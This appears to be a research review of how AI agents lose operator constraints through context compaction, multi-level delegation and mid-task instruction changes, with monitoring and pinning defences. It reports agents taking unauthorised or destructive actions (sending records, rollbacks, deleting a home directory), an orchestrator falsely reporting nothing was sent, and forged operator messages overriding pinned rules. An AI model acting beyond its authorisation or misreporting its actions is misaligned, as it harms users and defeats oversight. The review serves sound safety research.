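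The 30% average combines very different results for two kinds of rule. Five of the nine tasks use arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases, and violations of these rose by 50 points. The other four involve actions that many models refuse anyway, such as reading out a customer's social security number, and violations rose by 6 points. The manager's approval condition is more like the purchase limit, because sending an invoice is ordinary office work that a model has no reason to delay unless told to.

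Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using only the five company-rule tasks. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 93% of runs with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM's. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but the differences are large. They suggest that a developer can't make up for an orchestrator's poor summaries by choosing a more cautious model for the subagent.

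Shorter summaries lost the rule more often. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. Chen chose a tight limit for the main experiment, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use.

### Is it the shortening or the missing rule?

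A compacted history differs from the original in many ways, and an agent might behave worse simply because it has less to go on. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separate this from the loss of the rule. Their outcome measure is "loss of control", which they define by what happens in the environment. An agent has lost control if at some step t

a_t ∉ A_auth(s_t) and Δ(s_t, a_t) ≠ ∅

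and nothing interrupts the change. Here s_t is the state of the environment, a_t is the agent's action, A_auth(s_t) is the set of actions the operator has authorised, and Δ (unrelated to Chen's) is the resulting change outside the agent. Considering a forbidden action doesn't count, and neither does an attempt that the system blocks. This is a narrower idea than the phrase may suggest. An agent that sent one unapproved invoice would meet the definition.

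They ran five models on four simulated jobs, with 100 runs for each version of the context:

| What the agent has in context | Loss of control |
|---|---|
| The full original history | 0% |
| A summary that keeps the constraints | 0% |
| A summary that omits the constraints | 87% |

In one job, the operator asks for a plan to roll back a failed software release and forbids the agent from carrying it out. If a preliminary check fails, the agent must report this and wait for the release owner. The shortened summary includes the goal, the failed check and the statement that "a direct rollback target is available", but omits the constraints. The agent then performs the rollback. When the constraints are restored to the summary, the same model asks the owner for permission. Much as in the invoice case, the operator authorised the agent only to prepare the action, and the agent carried it out.

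Ying and colleagues removed the constraints themselves, so the 87% figure measures how agents behave without the rule, not how often real summaries drop it. They also chose four jobs with high failure rates. Across all ten jobs in the wider study, the rate of loss of control was 62% without the constraints and returned to 0% when the constraints were restored.

The agent also has to be able to take the forbidden action. In an earlier experiment on six other jobs, agents without their constraints lost control in 55% of runs when they had a tool for that action and in 0% when they didn't.

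In the same experiment, agents with their constraints intact still lost control in 9.3% of runs when the forbidden tool was available, so compaction can't explain those failures.

### Rules that are present but ignored

Wang and colleagues have the clearest comparison of neglect and deletion. They gave gpt-oss-120b a choice of two answers, only one of which respected a constraint. When the prompt contained no constraint, the model picked the compliant answer 46% to 51% of the time, about what guessing would give. It picked that answer 59% to 71% of the time when the constraint was at the start of a full 100,000-token history, and 94% to almost 100% of the time when the constraint came after a summary, just before the question. The model could follow these instructions, but it often didn't when they were far back in a long history.

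Gamage (*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, 2026) argues that this affects prohibitions more than positive orders. In the experiment, each agent helped to debug a web application and read a policy file early on. The file listed three things to do in every response, such as including an incident number, and five things never to do, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the agent had to write a long report on the incident. Contexts reached about 35,000 tokens at most, well inside the models' windows, so the policy never left the context.

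Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of the reports it wrote at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Every response included the incident number, so an operator who checked only for that would have missed the decline.

The general claim has weaker support than this example. Only four of the 12 models have results for each rule, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed nearly everything. In the other three, the bullet-point rule accounts for most of the decline. Mistral also used more code blocks over time, but compliance with the bans on headers, first-person pronouns and the word "however" mostly stayed at 90% or above. Qwen 3.5 did badly on one positive instruction, ending its responses with the required tag in fewer than half of runs at every depth. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage leaves open whether a rule like "never reveal API keys" would fade at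 the same rate.

Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that the model copies its own earlier responses. When it includes the incident number, it leaves an example in its history for the next response to follow. Obeying a ban leaves no such example, and a single violation leaves an example of breaking it. Gamage considers this but favours the view that the policy gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

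Gamage proposes repeating the prohibitions every few turns, before compliance falls below half. The experiment does not test this, but Wang and colleagues' results for constraints placed just before the question suggest it would help. For a subagent, the harness could reinsert the approval condition just before any call to the sending tool.

### Why task scores barely move

Despite what compaction loses, agents that compact often mostly do no worse work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on long technical tasks, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They set compaction to start at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, but its scores stayed about the same, as did those of Claude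 Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, was the exception, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

The summaries preserved the rules much less reliably than the scores. The program-rebuilding task has three rules against cheating: a ban on copying the original, a ban on internet access, and a requirement to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. This happened despite an explicit instruction in the summary prompt to include constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

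Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real sessions between people and coding agents and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. Of these, 19% were missing from the next summary. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

These findings are consistent because an agent can recover only one of the two kinds of instruction from its project files. If it loses track of what it is building, it can open the files and find out, but none of them contains the rule to stay off the internet. The benchmark score depends mostly on the finished product, so losing a rule barely changes it. The tests by Chen and by Ying and colleagues end with an opportunity to break the rule, so the loss shows up immediately. A benchmark that counted correct invoice drafts on Friday would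 give full marks to an agent that had lost the approval condition on Wednesday.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to misconduct. When agents cheated on the program-rebuilding task, they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have caused the cheating to start. For the real sessions, Salle and colleagues measured only what the summaries contained, not what the agents did next.

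They report that 81% of constraints were kept overall, far above the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, and they inserted constraints into histories that often had nothing to do with them. But even for constraints from real software requests, none of their summarising methods kept more than 28.6%. The model that writes the summary probably explains part of the gap. The kind of history also matters, since GPT-5.4-mini with the Pi prompt kept 98% of constraints in research sessions but only 6.7% in long chats on many topics.

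### Keeping constraints out of the summary

Telling the summariser to preserve constraints helps, but most are still lost in long chats. When Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's prompt, the survival rate of constraints in these chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

In Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, the harness copies the rules into a separate store that compaction doesn't touch, restores them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still there. In the main experiment, this brought violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Agents didn't become too cautious either, completing 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the conversation.

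To decide which instructions to pin, Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints in their three main settings, and adding it after the summary raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

This approach would need some changes to suit delegation. The small model's prompt tells it to skip instructions that apply only to the current task, so it might leave out "issue nothing before I approve". For a subagent, the "user" is the orchestrator, so the list would preserve any errors in the orchestrator's brief. Only a check against the manager's own message (re-anchoring) would catch those errors.

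Wang and colleagues describe how the list gains constraints and avoids duplicates, but not how it drops one that the user has withdrawn. If the manager later says that a deputy may approve the invoices instead, the harness could keep restoring the old condition after every compaction. A pinned rule therefore needs a label showing which revision it came from, and the harness needs a way to replace the rule.

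Replacement is risky because an attacker with a way to place text in the agent's context can try to get rules removed. In Chen's tests, a forged operator message announcing a new policy raised violations from 0% to 17% when the rules were pinned. Adding a label saying that the conversation could not override the rules only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that real updates have to reach the harness through a separate trusted channel, because a model can't reliably tell real operator messages from forged ones when both arrive as text.

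## Whether loss grows with each layer of delegation

A subagent can start subagents of its own, so the manager's words may go through several restatements before they reach the agent that sends the invoices. In the simplest model of this, each handoff keeps the approval condition with some probability p, and the chance that the condition survives n handoffs is

p^n

If the condition has a 90% chance of surviving each handoff, it survives three handoffs 73% of the time, five handoffs 59% and ten handoffs 35%. If the chance is 99%, it survives ten handoffs 90% of the time. So a small flaw in how agents write briefs would matter much more in a system with many layers of delegation than in one with few.

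The model assumes that every handoff carries the same risk, that what happens at one handoff doesn't affect the next, and that an agent can't recover a condition its brief left out. None of these assumptions is quite right. An orchestrator that turns a person's message into a brief has more rewriting to do than a supervisor that passes on a finished brief, so the first handoff may be the riskiest. Outcomes at different handoffs are related, because some conditions are easier to keep than others at every step. And an agent can recover a lost condition if it has another source, such as a CLAUDE.md file.

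The model also predicts where losses should happen. Of the chains that lose the condition somewhere in n handoffs, the share that lose it at the first is

(1 − p) / (1 − p^n)

If each of three handoffs preserves an instruction with probability p = 0.9, 37% of losses happen at the first handoff. As p approaches 1, that share falls towards a third, because a loss is then about equally likely at each handoff.

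### Telephone games

Before anyone had built a benchmark of delegation, the closest evidence came from experiments modelled on the game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell on a bend. In the version Llama 3.1 8B produced after 10 rounds through Thai, a bus was fined, and by round 100 a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

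Errors accumulated, but the rate depended heavily on the task. A judge model measured the share of facts in each version that the original supported. When Llama translated news articles, that share fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points per round of translation through French and 1.8 through Thai. A lower temperature (less randomness in the model's choice of words) and a more restrictive prompt both reduced the decline. At the French rate, three handoffs would leave about one more fact in a hundred unsupported, which is a small loss. That rate may not apply to delegation, though, because an orchestrator writing a brief has to decide what to leave out, while a translator is supposed to keep everything.

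*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, gives a reason to doubt that such decay is general. The researchers reproduced five representative experiments under stricter design rules, which include giving agents lasting memory and neutral prompts. Several reported effects vanished or reversed, including message decay in the telephone game. The researchers also point out that earlier studies often told the relaying agents merely to paraphrase. They were examining whether these simulations resemble human societies, so they don't estimate p for a working agent. But if decay can disappear when the set-up changes, no single value of p will describe a model in every system.

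### Three levels of supervisors

*MasDrift*, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, measures delegation directly. It has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, a user asks for preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval, and the agents have tools for both. No task involves an attacker. In one task, which is close to the invoice example, the agents have to check pending vendor payments and draft a batch for approval, but they also have a tool that issues the payments. The average task has about four required steps, three reserved actions and 11 tools.

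Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with nine arrangements of agents. One was a single agent, and three were networks of two, four or eight peers, any of which could hand work to any other. Three were trees with one, two or three levels of delegation, in which supervisors divided the work and workers at the bottom carried it out. The last two added specialised roles to the four-peer network and the two-level tree. They used five models, each filling every role, and a sixth configuration that paired a strong orchestrator with weaker subagents.

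An unauthorised action is a reserved tool call that takes effect. A program detects such calls by the tool's name. A separate judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the handoffs and decides whether the constraint was weakened or missing for an agent that went on to act. The table averages the five single-model configurations and leaves out the specialised roles.

| Arrangement | Unauthorised action | Judged constraint loss | All required steps done | Tool calls per run |
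|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | – | 85.1% | 6.3 |
| Two peers | 0.8% | 9.6% | 87.0% | 10.0 |
| Four peers | 0.8% | 10.7% | 86.3% | 9.9 |
| Eight peers | 0.6% | 9.9% | 85.7% | 9.7 |
| Tree, one level | 2.7% | 14.7% | 93.9% | 15.0 |
| Tree, two levels | 11.7% | 10.4% | 98.1% | 32.6 |
| Tree, three levels | 19.8% | 12.9% | 98.6% | 68.8 |

With the specialised roles included, unauthorised actions occurred in 0.7% of tasks for peer networks and 11.7% for trees. Trees also finished far more of the work. But the third level raised completion by only half a percentage point over the second, while unauthorised actions rose by another eight points.

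In these tests, harm grows with each layer of delegation, but judged loss of the constraint doesn't. The average for loss depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rates were between 35% and 64%. Without that model, the average is about 2.6% at one level, 3.7% at two and 3.6% at three, so it still doesn't rise with each level.

The location of the losses doesn't fit p^n either. At three levels, the judge placed 71.9% of them at the first handoff. For the simple model to produce that share over three handoffs, p would have to be about 0.30, and then 97% of runs would lose the constraint. The measured average was 12.9%. If p is instead set to match that total, it comes to about 0.955, and only 35% of losses should fall at the first handoff. (The judge seems to number handoffs in the order they happen, not by depth, since 11.7% of losses in one-level trees fall at the second. That makes the fit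 worse, because a three-level tree has 14 downward handoffs.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that adding levels of delegation adds agents that can act after a constraint has already been lost. This is plausible, but most of the evidence on where losses occur comes from one model. Teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol produced about three-quarters of all the located losses and, judging by the rates in the main results, 506 of the 541 at three levels. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, only 52.7% of losses occurred at the first handoff and 44.5% at the second. The concentration at the first handoff may therefore largely reflect how Sol briefs other agents.

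Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. The breakdown by location lists 733 losses for Qwen3.7 Plus and 110 for DeepSeek, while the main results imply about 55 and 326. The paper reports 600 tasks for every condition, but its token totals add up only if the all-Sol teams ran 200 tasks per arrangement and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran 200 at three levels. The large difference between trees and peers still holds, but small differences between cells are weak evidence because of these inconsistencies and because each task ran only once per condition.

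### Violations with the constraint still in the brief

In several configurations, lost wording was too rare to explain most of the unauthorised actions. At three levels, Qwen took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, and the judge found a lost constraint in 1.3%. Even if every loss led to a violation, losses would account for only about 4% of the violations. For Gemini, the figures were 23.0% and 1.0%. Across the 40 combinations of model and multi-agent arrangement, Xu and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between loss and unauthorised action (r = −0.26), although the correlation should be positive if lost wording caused the violations.

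The judge may have missed some losses, since it found 83% of those that human raters had marked in a set of runs. Correcting for that would raise Qwen's 1.3% to about 1.6%. The larger count of Qwen losses in the location data doesn't close the gap either. At three levels, the losses in Sol-led teams leave at most 35 for the other four models combined, while Qwen took reserved actions in about 200 tasks.

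Something else must have led agents to act, and the prompts are an obvious candidate. Xu and colleagues told workers in the trees to complete their task "end-to-end" and to "use all relevant workspace tools implied by the packet". They told supervisors to call any tool that still seemed useful before finishing. They told the single agent that it was responsible for "staying within what the user asked for". A worker whose brief includes both drafting a payment batch and a line about approval has therefore been pushed to use its tools, while the single agent has been reminded to hold back. Comparing a single agent with a tree thus partly compares the instructions they were given.

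The trees' prompts included pressure to act, but they also required supervisors to write every brief under fixed headings, one of which was the user's authorisation boundary. That template may partly explain the low loss rates for most models. An orchestrator without that heading might well do worse.

Deeper trees also did far more work. The number of tool calls per run rose from 15 to nearly 69 between one and three levels, for the same tasks. If each call has a small chance q of being a reserved one, the chance of at least one in m calls is

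1 − (1 − q)^m

Setting q to match the one-level result of 2.7% gives about 12% at 69 calls, compared with the 19.8% measured. Extra activity could therefore explain around half of the rise, even if handoffs did no further damage. This estimate is rough, partly because reserved calls cluster. Qwen made between four and five per affected run at three levels.

Supervisors also had to brief every agent directly below them before finishing, so a task with four required steps went to eight workers in a three-level tree. The permitted steps may have been done by the time the later workers started, leaving only the reserved ones undone. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by varying the number of workers while keeping the depth fixed.

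Xu and colleagues use the eight-peer network to show that the number of agents isn't the cause, since it has as many agents doing tasks as the three-level tree. But peer runs allowed at most six handoffs and made about a seventh as many tool calls as the tree. Activity doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because peer networks made about two-thirds as many calls as one-level trees and had less than a third of their unauthorised actions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that depth, handoffs and tool calls rise together in their design, so they can't attribute the effect to depth alone.

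An agent can also have the user's exact words and still misjudge what they cover. In the vendor-payment task, the user asks for a batch "for approval before any payment is initiated". The benchmark also treats emailing the vendors, changing payment statuses and posting to the ledger as off limits, though the user only implies this. Single agents nearly always inferred it correctly. A worker given only part of the job may find it harder to see that posting to the ledger comes after approval.

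### A strong orchestrator with weaker subagents

Companies can save money by putting an expensive model in charge of cheaper ones, since the workers use most of the tokens. Xu and colleagues tested this arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol as the orchestrator and GPT-5.4 Nano as every supervisor and worker below it. Across the four kinds of tree, the mixed teams took unauthorised actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for all-Nano teams and 1.0% for all-Sol teams.

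In this table, each cell gives the rate of judged constraint loss and then the rate of unauthorised actions.

| Levels | All Sol | Sol leading Nano | All Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63.5% / 0.0% | 57.0% / 2.7% | 1.0% / 6.0% |
| Two | 37.0% / 1.5% | 37.5% / 32.0% | 1.5% / 7.7% |
| Three | 50.5% / 1.0% | 67.5% / 39.5% | 2.7% / 15.3% |

Xu and colleagues explain that Sol often leaves the constraint out of the briefs it writes, and that Sol workers hold back anyway while Nano workers don't. The two- and three-level results fit this explanation well. A company that tested only all-Sol teams would see almost no violations and could miss the poor briefs.

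The one-level result doesn't fit. Sol briefed the Nano workers directly and lost or weakened the constraint in 57.0% of tasks. Yet the workers took an unauthorised action in only 2.7% of tasks, less often than when Nano briefed them, even though Nano almost never lost the constraint. Adding a second level raised unauthorised actions twelvefold, although judged loss went down. The two-level setup adds a layer of Nano supervisors between Sol and the workers, and it involves more than twice as many tool calls.

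Xu and colleagues describe two runs in detail that suggest what those supervisors may have been doing. In the first, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted the packet prepared for a nurse to review before anything was sent. Sol included this restriction in its briefs to both supervisors. One supervisor then forwarded empty messages to its two workers, and each of them sent the record to the school. The other supervisor's branch, which still had the restriction, stopped at the draft and asked the user. In its final report, Sol wrongly stated that nothing had been sent.

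In the second run, a cardiologist wanted a consultation note drafted for signature. Sol's first brief, about 1,700 characters long, mentioned the signature but didn't forbid sending the note. The supervisor again forwarded an empty message, and the worker below it sent, published and filed the note. Sol's brief to the other supervisor did include the restriction, but that supervisor also forwarded an empty message, and both of its workers took the same three actions. Xu and colleagues blame Sol's omission in the first brief, but including the restriction there would apparently have made no difference.

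In this software, a handoff passes on whatever the sender wrote just before calling the transfer tool, so a supervisor that calls the tool without writing anything passes on an empty message, which isn't really a restatement. Xu and colleagues give no overall count of empty handoffs. If they are common, the transfer tool causes part of the effect, and a developer could remove that part by having the harness reject blank briefs.

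### Checking calls against the original request

Xu and colleagues tried two defences, and both work by turning the user's request into a list of rules. A separate model reads the request u and the names and descriptions of the available tools T, and compiles a policy:

P₀ = Compile(u, T)

The policy has exactly one rule for each tool, which gives the tool's scope (what it may be used on, and for whom) and its stage. There are three stages: the request already authorises the tool, the user has to approve first, or the tool is off limits. For the vendor-payment task, the compiler marked drafting the batch as authorised, issuing payments as needing approval, and searching the policy manual as off limits because the task didn't require it.

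When an agent tries to make a call c, a monitor checks it against a policy P:

M(c; P) = V_max(ρ, ζ)

ρ is 0 if the call's details fall within the scope, 1 if that is unclear and 2 if they fall outside it. ζ is 0, 1 or 2 for the three stages in the order above. The monitor uses the larger number to decide whether to allow the call (V₀), ask the user to confirm it (V₁) or deny it (V₂). If a subagent tried to send one of the 11 invoices before the manager approved, ρ would be 0 and ζ would be 1, so the monitor would ask the manager to confirm the call. If it tried to send the disputed invoice, ρ would be 2 and the monitor would deny the call.

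The defences differ in which policy the monitor uses. In re-anchoring, every call goes against P₀, however many agents stand between the user and the caller. In the other design, each handoff h_i passes down a policy based on the sender's own:

P_{i+1} = Atten(P_i, h_i) ⊑ P_i

The symbol ⊑ means the new policy is at least as restrictive for every tool. A model proposes the restrictions for each subagent, and ordinary code discards anything that would widen the sender's policy. (Signed tokens can enforce the same narrowing cryptographically.) The monitor then checks a call against P_k, the policy after k handoffs.

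The next table pools all eight multi-agent arrangements. Its last two columns show the percentage-point change in the share of tasks with every required step done.

| Configuration | Unauthorised, no defence | With re-anchoring | With narrowing | Completion, re-anchoring | Completion, narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
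| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

The narrowing policy led to fewer unauthorised actions than re-anchoring, but it blocked between 7.1% and 54.5% of the calls that the task required, while re-anchoring blocked between 0.4% and 3.5%. It also increased the workers' token use by 16% to 42%, compared with 7% to 19% for re-anchoring.

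The narrowing policy blocks so much because a supervisor has to decide in advance which tools every agent below it will need. The model that proposes the restrictions is given the inherited policy, the subtask and the subagent's role, but not the user's request. If it closes the drafting tool for a subagent whose first job is to collect records, no agent further down can reopen it. When a proposed rule is missing or malformed, the code requires confirmation before that tool can be used, and when branches join, the strictest rule applies. Each precaution is sensible on its own, but they all make the policy more restrictive. The p^n model arguably fits this design better than it fits lost constraints, because a permission the work needs has to survive every handoff and the code never restores one that is lost. Xu and colleagues pool their results across arrangements here, so the results don't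 show whether blocking grows with depth.

Most of the violations that remain under re-anchoring are reserved actions that the software approved automatically, because the experiment had no live user to answer requests for confirmation. Xu and colleagues then rescored the same runs as if the user had refused every request. Unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% or less in every configuration. Completion fell by a further 1.1 points at most, except for Sol, which lost 5.8. A real manager would presumably approve some requests and refuse others. There would be few to answer, since the monitor asked for confirmation on only 1.1% to 2.7% of calls. The rescoring doesn't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. They might have finished the job another way, or tried something worse.

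Re-anchoring may also work partly by reminding agents of the rules. With the defence on, judged constraint loss dropped from 44.7% to 1.1% in all-Sol teams and from 47.1% to 0.9% in mixed teams. Xu and colleagues also append text about the policy to the agents' prompts in the defended runs, and the supervisors' template has authorisation headings that the defence can supply content for. One would expect this to improve the briefs, although Xu and colleagues write that nothing about the handoffs had changed. Separating the effect of the reminder from that of the monitor would require running each without the other.

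The compiled policy is itself a model's restatement, so it can be wrong. A compiler that treated "approved vendor invoices" as approval to send them would let every invoice through. But the error could enter at one point instead of 14, and the manager could read the rules before work began. In these tests, the monitor's accuracy, averaged over required and reserved calls, was about 97.7% to 99.2%. However, the requests never changed during a run. After a revision, P₀ would need replacing, as a pinned rule would.

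### The deleted home directory

Xu and colleagues introduce their benchmark with a real incident from July 2026. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, asked Codex to clean up a project directory, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a subagent reviewing the work reportedly got the value of $HOME (the location of a user's personal files) wrong and ran a command that began deleting his home directory. Shumer stopped it after it had deleted most of his files.

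*MasDrift* treats this as authority lost in delegation, because the user authorised work on one directory and a subagent deleted far more. That describes the outcome, but OpenAI gives a different account of the cause. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that such deletions mostly happened when Codex had full access to the computer, without a sandbox or automatic review. In these cases, he wrote, the model tries to point $HOME at a temporary directory and "mistakenly deletes $HOME instead". Sottiaux was describing a handful of reports together, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects his explanation to the developer who lost nearly everything on his Mac.

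If that is what happened, the subagent was trying to do something within its mandate but acted on the wrong target, and a brief that quoted Shumer word for word would not have prevented the mistake. Showing that delegation was at fault would require the brief the subagent received, which none of these accounts includes. The comparison with *MasDrift*'s mixed teams is also loose, because no report mentions a weaker model running the command, and all-Sol teams in the benchmark rarely took unauthorised actions.

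Some evidence suggests a broader problem of overreach. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that OpenAI had warned in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that the model might look for alternatives and take destructive actions instead of asking. Prompts that urged persistence made this worse. This tendency may have made deletions of this kind more likely, but it comes from the model and could appear even without a subagent.

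Re-anchoring might have stopped the deletion whichever explanation is right. The command reportedly contained the full path of the home directory, and a monitor comparing that path with "clean up this project" should have found a mismatch. But this check would be harder than any in *MasDrift*, which has no coding tasks. The tools in *MasDrift* have narrow purposes, such as issuing a payment, so a tool's name is usually enough to tell whether approval is needed. A coding agent does much of its work through a single command-line tool that can list a folder or erase a disk, so the monitor would have to work out what each command would do.

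## When the person changes the instruction after work has begun

The requests in *MasDrift* stayed the same throughout each run, but real users change their minds. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted 751 times in one month of a coding agent's records when a turn was aborted and a new task began.

Suppose the morning of the invoices goes like this:

| Time | Event |
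|---|---|
| 9:00 | The manager sends revision 1, covering 12 invoices |
| 9:30 | The orchestrator starts a subagent with the brief "process the 12 vendor invoices by Friday" |
| 10:00 | The manager sends revision 2, which removes the disputed invoice |
| 10:05 | The orchestrator finishes its current step and reads revision 2 |
| 10:20 | The subagent reaches the disputed invoice |

The mandate has been out of date since 10:00, but the orchestrator can't detect this until 10:05. It then has 15 minutes to reach the subagent. If it succeeds, the change causes almost no disruption. If it waits for the subagent's report, the subagent will draft an invoice that the manager has withdrawn, and may also send it if it has the sending tool.

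The time during which a stale action remains possible has three parts:

w = d_read + d_relay + d_flight

Here d_read is the time before the orchestrator reads the new revision (five minutes in this case). d_relay is the time before the change reaches the subagent or something that can block the subagent. d_flight is how long an action already under way can still take effect.

A correction can also arrive on time but still be incomplete. If the orchestrator only tells the subagent to drop the disputed invoice, the count will be right, but the subagent won't have the approval condition that the first brief left out.

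### What a subagent knows after it starts

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, give a formal statement of the problem. Suppose agent a starts subagent b at time t₀, and b receives a copy of a's memory, m(a). If a's memory has changed by some later time t, then

m(b) = m(a) at t₀ ≠ m(a) at t

When the person changes an instruction after a subagent has started, the subagent may still be carrying the old version. This is called memory snapshot divergence. For example, a fork that starts at half past nine doesn't automatically include changes made later. A subagent that started fresh has the same problem with its brief.

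Cai and colleagues examined three open-source frameworks. In OpenClaw, the assistant from the inbox incident, a subagent could start with its parent's whole chat history, but nothing synchronized the two afterwards. OpenClaw also lets the model decide whether to leave a fact in the chat or save it to a database or text file. If revision 2 is only in the orchestrator's chat, a subagent that looks in the file won't find it. Subagents in Hermes and Agent Zero start with less of the parent's context, but a parent's later correction doesn't reach them either.

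The experiment involved a change to a shared file in OpenClaw rather than to an instruction. One agent recorded a conclusion based on the file's old contents while another agent was changing them, and neither learned what the other had done. Cai and colleagues report that the same problems occurred with models from five more vendors, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but they give no rates. They blame the frameworks, which is plausible because a model can't act on a message it never receives.

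### A shared log of changes

Cai and colleagues propose a log that the parent and all its subagents can read. It would work as follows:

1. The framework divides the parent's memory into labelled segments and keeps a log, V. The parent controls the log, and nobody can edit or delete past entries.
2. When a segment changes, the framework adds an entry with the type of change (update or revoke), the segment and the time.
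3. Before acting on an item c from its context, the subagent looks in V for a later revocation of the segment that c came from:

   valid(c, b, t₀) ⟺ V has no entry ⟨revoke, seg(c), t⟩ with t > t₀

4. If the item is no longer valid, the subagent has to check the current state before going on.

In the invoice example, an entry made at 10:05 would be there for the subagent to find at 10:20.

The formula needs two changes before anyone implements it. It checks only for revocations, but Cai and colleagues treat an update as making the old contents stale when they apply the formula to their shared-file test. If the orchestrator logged revision 2 as an update, the formula as written would let the subagent carry on. The formula also compares each entry with the time the subagent started, so an old revocation of the same segment would still count against the subagent after it had loaded revision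 2. The comparison should use the time of the last read instead.

The log also depends on the framework being able to trace each item to the segment it came from. "Process the 12 vendor invoices by Friday" is the orchestrator's own wording, so the framework can connect it to the manager's message only if something recorded that link.

Even with a correct log, a model might skip the check or ignore the result. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version, in which the framework itself runs the check at the moment an action would take effect. They don't report measurements of either version.

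### Ways to deliver or enforce a change

In many systems, the orchestrator can adjust a subagent's task only after the subagent finishes. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, calculate the resulting delay. If a change is equally likely to come at any point in a run of H steps, the average delay is H/2, and the chance of a correction within δ steps is

P(delay ≤ δ) = δ/H, for δ ≤ H

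In a 40-step run, the correction comes 20 steps late on average and has a 12.5% chance of coming within five.

The table compares this with five alternatives, counting from when the orchestrator has read the new revision. No study tests all of them on the same task, so most entries follow from how each design works.

| Design | How long a stale action remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the subagent to finish | The rest of the run | Work done under the old instruction |
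| Stop and restart | Until the stop takes effect, plus any action under way | Finished work, unless something saves it |
| Message the running subagent | Until its current step ends, or longer if it misreads the message | A few tokens, with the old text still in context |
| Check a shared record every k steps | Up to k steps, about half that on average | Repeated checks |
| Refuse actions with an old revision number | Almost no time after the record changes, except for actions already let through | A check at every tool, and valid work that gets refused |
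| Let the mandate expire after T minutes | Up to T minutes, about half that on average | Renewals, and idle subagents when a renewal is late |

Stopping a subagent is quick only if the orchestrator is free to do it. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a system in which a manager model can cancel a running subtask or rewrite one that hasn't started. But the system mostly calls the manager when a subagent finishes or when there is room to run another. It also limits how many times the manager can change the plan, so a revised instruction that arrived after the manager reached the limit would not change the plan. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that an action from a cancelled run can still take effect after a framework reports the cancellation.

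Some products let the orchestrator message a subagent. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, the command-line version of Codex gives the orchestrator separate tools to start a subagent, send it more input, resume it, wait for it and close it. The orchestrator decides when to use these tools, so the person's change reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator passes it on. The subagent then has both the old brief and the new message in its context, and it may follow the wrong one.

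With revision numbers, safety no longer depends on the subagent reading anything. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues built a version of this called RETIRE for the servers that run language models, in which every piece of work carries a version number. When the harness replaces version 1 with version 2, the server first stops accepting output from version 1, including text already waiting in a queue. After that, it saves whatever processed context version 2 can reuse and starts the new run. It can clean up the old run later.

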